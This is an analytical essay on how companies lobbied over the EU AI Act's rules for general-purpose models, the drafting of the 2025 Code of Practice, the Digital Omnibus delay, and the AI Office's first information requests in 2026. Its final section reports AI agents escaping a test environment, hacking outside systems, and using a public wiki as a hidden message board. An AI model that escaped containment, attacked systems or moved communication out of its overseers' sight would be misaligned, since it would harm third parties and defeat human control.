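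About 150 established European companies also objected, signing an open letter that warned heavy regulation of foundation models would bring "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks". Its initiators included the chairman of Airbus and Cédric O, a former French digital minister. As a minister in 2022, O had said "we need more regulation", but he had since become an adviser to Mistral and its main lobbyist.

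Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) answered in March that the start-ups and Big Tech had captured the process together. It makes a strong case that the start-ups had access. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and its founder attended a cabinet retreat. Mistral met Commission department head Roberto Viola just over two months after the company was created.

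Aleph Alpha also argued that the law should regulate applications of AI rather than the models, and the German government adopted this position. But Microsoft had told the Commission in March 2023 to focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", so the German government's position doesn't show who persuaded it.

The evidence that the two groups coordinated is weaker. In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the partnership was already being prepared during the negotiations, and reported that many participants had seen Big Tech lobby less near the end because Mistral was doing its "dirty work". Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft. These are reasonable questions, but CEO cites no document from before the December deal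 on the Act that shows coordination.

The companies' interests also diverged. A tier of rules for the largest models would spare a start-up with 22 employees and burden Google and OpenAI, Microsoft's partner. CEO itself writes that lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales". The start-ups and Big Tech appear to have opposed many of the same rules, with the start-ups having more influence in Paris and Berlin at the decisive moment.

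### The last compromise

Spain, which held the Council presidency, circulated a compromise on 28 November that merged the Council's Article 4b with the Parliament's Article 28b. The Council said it contained "only very limited obligations". All general-purpose models would need an evaluation and documentation, and those with "systemic risk" would have further duties. A model would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^26 floating point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs. The draft also kept part of the Council's approach, under which systems capable of high-risk uses would have to meet requirements that the Commission would adapt later.

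After some 36 hours of talks in December, the institutions agreed on a stricter threshold, lowering it tenfold to 10^25 FLOP. But they loosened the text by requiring evaluations only for models with systemic risk, and by including no article in the final law that extends adapted high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems.

### What the final law requires

The law distinguishes a general-purpose model from the systems that companies build with it. The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out four duties for every provider of a general-purpose model:

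- keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give downstream providers enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties, subject to protection for trade secrets;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rightsholders who opt out of having their works mined for data;
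- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training.

The first two duties do not apply to a model released under a free and open-source licence if its weights (the numbers that training produces), architecture and usage information are public. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required, and the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Developers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, according to a table in Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act* (2024).

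According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. By that estimate, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, while training one with 70 billion parameters on the same data takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below it.

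Compute is easy to measure, but it is only a proxy for danger. Better training methods can make a small model as capable as an older large one, so the Commission must adjust the threshold when necessary. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the criteria, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains.

Providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties under Article 55. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke unwanted behavior. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Article 56 provides for codes of practice, which providers may use to show compliance. Those that do not follow a code must show compliance in another adequate way.

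The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules. The European Commission's *Article 101* page puts the maximum at 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €200 billion could be fined up to €6 billion.

For the CV-ranking tool, the small firm is the provider of a high-risk system and bears all the duties that apply to one. The model's developer must give the firm usable information about the model but does not have to check the training data for hiring bias, so this is a light version of arrangement (b). If the firm builds on an open-source model without systemic risk, the developer does not have to provide even that information.

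### What the companies won and lost

| Issue | What companies asked for | Council, December 2022 | Article 28b, June 2023 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk requirements for general-purpose AI | None by default (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI) | The whole high-risk chapter, once the Commission had adapted it | Separate duties instead | Separate duties instead |
| Risk assessment | Only the most capable models (Microsoft), and only in high-risk uses (Google) | Part of the postponed chapter | All foundation models | Models with systemic risk, whatever their use |
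| Outside checks | No references to independent experts (Microsoft) | Developers check themselves | Independent experts take part | Developers test their own models, but the Commission can demand access to evaluate them |
| Copyright | No disclosure rule (Google, Microsoft, Meta) | No specific rule | Summary of protected training material | Copyright policy and public summary of all training content |
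| Energy | "Energy efficiency" in place of environmental impact (Microsoft) | No specific rule | Reporting on environmental impact | Energy consumption, in documentation for the authorities |

Under the final law, a general-purpose model is not high-risk merely because somebody could use it to rank job applicants. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had all pressed this point in 2022, and it was the companies' biggest gain. Most developers also avoided the Parliament's proposed duty to assess risks to fundamental rights. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that "only a set of transparency rules remains" for models below the threshold, which is nearly right, although the copyright policy goes beyond transparency. It also counted GPT-4 as the only model above the threshold in March 2024, but a fixed threshold was bound to cover more models as companies trained larger ones.

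The final law has a chapter on general-purpose AI, with fines, although Microsoft had wanted no section on it. The law kept the copyright summary despite objections from three of the world's largest companies, and made it broader than in the Parliament's version. Google did not get the limit to high-risk uses that it wanted either. The law also dropped the exemption that the Council had offered developers in 2022, which would have freed providers from their duties if they excluded high-risk uses in the instructions.

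The companies got a much shorter list of requirements than the Council's text had proposed, but the legislators fixed that list in the law itself. The companies could no longer hope to have the core duties removed when the Commission wrote an implementing act.

Two of Schyns's three predictions came true. The final definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and the Act's definition of AI no longer includes the Commission's broad list of techniques. Her third prediction, that strict obligations for general-purpose systems were unlikely, was right for smaller models, whose developers mainly have to document and disclose information about them. But developers of the largest models must test for systemic risks and reduce them, or risk a fine that could run into billions of euros.

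## The code of practice and the first enforcement, 2025–2026

The final law does not list the systemic risks that developers of the largest models must assess, or define what counts as an adequate test for those risks. It also does not specify what a developer's copyright policy must contain. Legislators left these details to a voluntary Code of Practice, which gave the companies a second chance to negotiate what their duties would mean in practice.

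The finished code has three chapters. The first, on transparency, includes a model documentation form that marks which items developers must pass on to downstream providers, such as the small firm with the CV-ranking tool. The second covers copyright, and the third, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk.

### Who had access to the drafters

The Commission appointed thirteen experts, who began drafting the code in September 2024, as Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. More than 1,000 stakeholders expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission's AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. In April 2025 CEO and the German campaign group LobbyControl published an investigation of the process, based on interviews with insiders and leaked lobby papers.

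According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, model providers had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported invitation list, which also included Mistral.

Rights groups, publishers, academics and smaller firms were limited to working-group meetings and crowded plenaries. They submitted questions beforehand through Slido, an online polling tool, and voted for the ones they wanted answered. They could not unmute themselves, and Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression organisation Article 19 said they could react to other speakers only with emojis. Civil society got its own workshop after the third draft. She said officials told participants at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

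In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Providers were indeed outnumbered, making up roughly one in ten of the approved organisations, but they had less need of numbers because they could talk directly to the drafters. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Kroet that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the workshops that only providers could attend.

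There were practical reasons for those workshops. The drafters needed to know what developers could technically do, and a voluntary code that no developer signed would have achieved little. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that officials did not want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society. But the companies' privileges seem to have continued until late in the process. In June, Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* criticised the Commission for giving a few leading US companies exclusive access to the latest version of the text.

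The investigation also looked at three contractors that supported the AI Office: the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera, and the think tank CEPS. Wavestone won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, while it was working on the code. Accenture, which describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, bought Intellera in April 2024. CEPS's corporate members, which pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

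These ties are well documented, but their effect on the code is not. Insiders said the contractors organised meetings, handled communications, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. The contractors could have given some comments more weight than others in their summaries, but CEO offers no example of this. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told CEO that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest, though they could be problematic "from a political, democratic or representative point of view".

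In June 2025, CEO and LobbyControl took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about maladministration in EU institutions, as Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025). The Ombudsman's February 2026 inquiry is separate from this complaint and concerns energy reporting.

### Discrimination and training data, draft by draft

The second draft, from December 2024, separated "systemic risks", which signatories would have to identify and mitigate, from additional risks for them to consider. In confidential papers to national governments, Google and Microsoft both asked the drafters, in identical wording, to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the first group to the second, and the third draft made that change.

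This is better evidence than anything Schyns had on the Council in 2022, because it includes a specific request, its recipients and a matching change in the next draft. The identical sentences also make coordination very likely, whether the companies worked together directly or copied the same trade association text. But they don't prove that the drafters moved the item because of the request.

The legal argument for moving it was that the Act defines systemic risks as specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, and a small, old model can discriminate too. But hundreds of hiring tools may rely on the same popular model. If that model marks down applicants with foreign-sounding names, the same person could lose out at every employer that uses one of those tools, and no small firm would discover this by testing only its own product.

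On copyright, the second draft asked signatories to carry out due diligence on datasets they obtained from others. Google and Microsoft objected that the copyright measures would "reverse the burden of proof", because developers would have to show that they had complied.

| Provision | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the mandatory list of systemic risks | On the list for "potential consideration", if reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities | Not among the four risks that providers must always assess, but discrimination is an example they must consider when they look for others |
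| Datasets from third parties | Copyright due diligence | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | No separate commitment |

Providers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The companies kept most of what they had won on discrimination in the third draft, though considering the subject is no longer optional for providers. They gained more on third-party datasets, because even the softer wording was removed. Copyright law still applies to these datasets, but signatories make no specific promise about them.

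Other wording became stricter again. The third draft committed signatories only to reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of output that infringes copyright, whereas the final code commits them to technical safeguards against it. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two rapporteurs, said that MEPs had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* quotes him as saying, "Model providers obtained important concessions, so there's no excuse not to uphold the Code."

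The companies were also pushing the Commission in a direction it had already taken. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) places the code in a "new political context", in which the Commission was cutting red tape to make Europe more competitive. The US government added to the pressure in April 2025 with a letter opposing the code. CEO is probably right that the companies fitted their message to the Commission's new priorities, but this also means that some of the softening might have happened without them.

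### Who signed

The Commission received the final text on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline. CCIA Europe, an association whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, said that the code still placed a disproportionate burden on providers and left signatories worse off than non-signatories. An earlier *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, filed in the German parliament's lobby register, had called the draft rules "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous".

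Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) defends the code, arguing that it could play a vital role in shaping global governance of AI, particularly for models with systemic risk. It also reports that some participants found the process inclusive but could not keep up with the speed of the drafting or its technical detail, a complaint that had little to do with privileged access.

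Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, Aleph Alpha and OpenAI signed the code that summer. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the first list of signatories.

### The Digital Omnibus

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce these duties before 2 August 2026. On 27 July 2026, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force and changed the timetable for the rest of the Act.

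The Commission had proposed the amendment in November 2025. It moved the start of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The proposal had linked the delay to the readiness of technical standards and of the bodies that check conformity, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

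This reversed the order governments had planned in 2022, when the requirements for general-purpose AI were to come later. The developer of a language model already faces possible fines, while a small firm that uses the model to rank CVs has no high-risk duties until December 2027. Until then, job applicants have to rely on data protection and anti-discrimination law.

The amendment changed little for general-purpose models themselves. Lawfare notes that the delay does not affect the Commission's powers over their providers, and the duties listed in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) are still those of the 2024 law. The amendment changed supervision more. The AI Office now enforces the rules for AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and for systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines.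 National authorities supervise the remaining systems, including those from small firms.

In January 2026 CEO and LobbyControl accused technology companies of shaping the amendment. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EUs roll back of digital rights* compares the Commission's proposals on AI and data protection with the positions of Big Tech and its associations. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* presents the accusation alongside company responses. Such a comparison can show that companies got what they wanted, but not that their lobbying was the cause, because the missing standards gave the Commission its own reason to delay. Even if the companies did shape the AI part, it did not postpone the duties that AI developers among them had as model providers.

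### The first requests for information

During the first year, the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, informal exchanges in which providers explain how they handle systemic risks. Before August 2026, the European Commission said it would continue these dialogues and use its formal powers where the dialogues were not enough. Those powers allow it to demand information or access to a model, order a provider to reduce risks, impose fines, and recall a model from the market.

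The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, quotes the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. The date of 29 August given by the news site Forkast therefore cannot be right.

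Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests. One set of questions concerned copyright. A year after the duty to publish a summary of training data began to apply, many developers had published only a sketchy one or none at all. Virkkunen said the Commission had written to those that had not published the summary form or had ignored informal questions, but she did not name them.

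The other set went to some developers of the most advanced models and covered how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. A company that sends a false, incomplete or misleading answer can be fined for that alone, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

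The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a separate channel for downstream providers to report the developers of the models they use. The small firm in the CV example could now report the developer if it withheld the information it owes.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the limits of the Act

The requests followed a series of security incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that one of its agents, a model that carries out tasks on its own, had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Days later Anthropic said its models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to officials quoted in Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

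The Commission's tone hardened over the following weeks. On 11 September Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By then OpenAI had reported another incident, in which its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. Cornelißen considers the date important because the Act requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the incident for weeks.

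In October Virkkunen disclosed at a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent information requests. The Office sent them to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Lawyers disagree, as Constantin (2026) notes in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The exemption for research before release, which Schyns had predicted, gives developers an argument that the Act does not apply. But the European Commission points out that providers must notify it as soon as they know they are *developing* one of the most advanced models, so at least one duty starts before release. The exemption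 would also be hard to invoke for a model that customers were already using when the test went wrong.

The Commission sent the two companies further questions in November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

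### Staff and sanctions

In spring 2026 the AI Office had 140 staff, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. It has since advertised for about 40 more contract staff. Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. A panel of 60 independent scientists and the EU's cybersecurity agency also help the office. By September the agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

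The shortage matters because developers of the largest models test those models themselves, and someone else must be able to check the results. In November, Pour Demain and two other organisations made this point in an open letter to EU leaders and asked for more capacity to verify what providers declare about their computing power and evaluations. The signatories also wanted the Commission to follow its questions with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

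The AI Office had issued no fines by early September, according to Forkast. In late November, Uuk said the Commission was still gathering information about the incidents. Its known formal steps against model developers up to then were requests for information, and it had not publicly found that any company had broken the rules.
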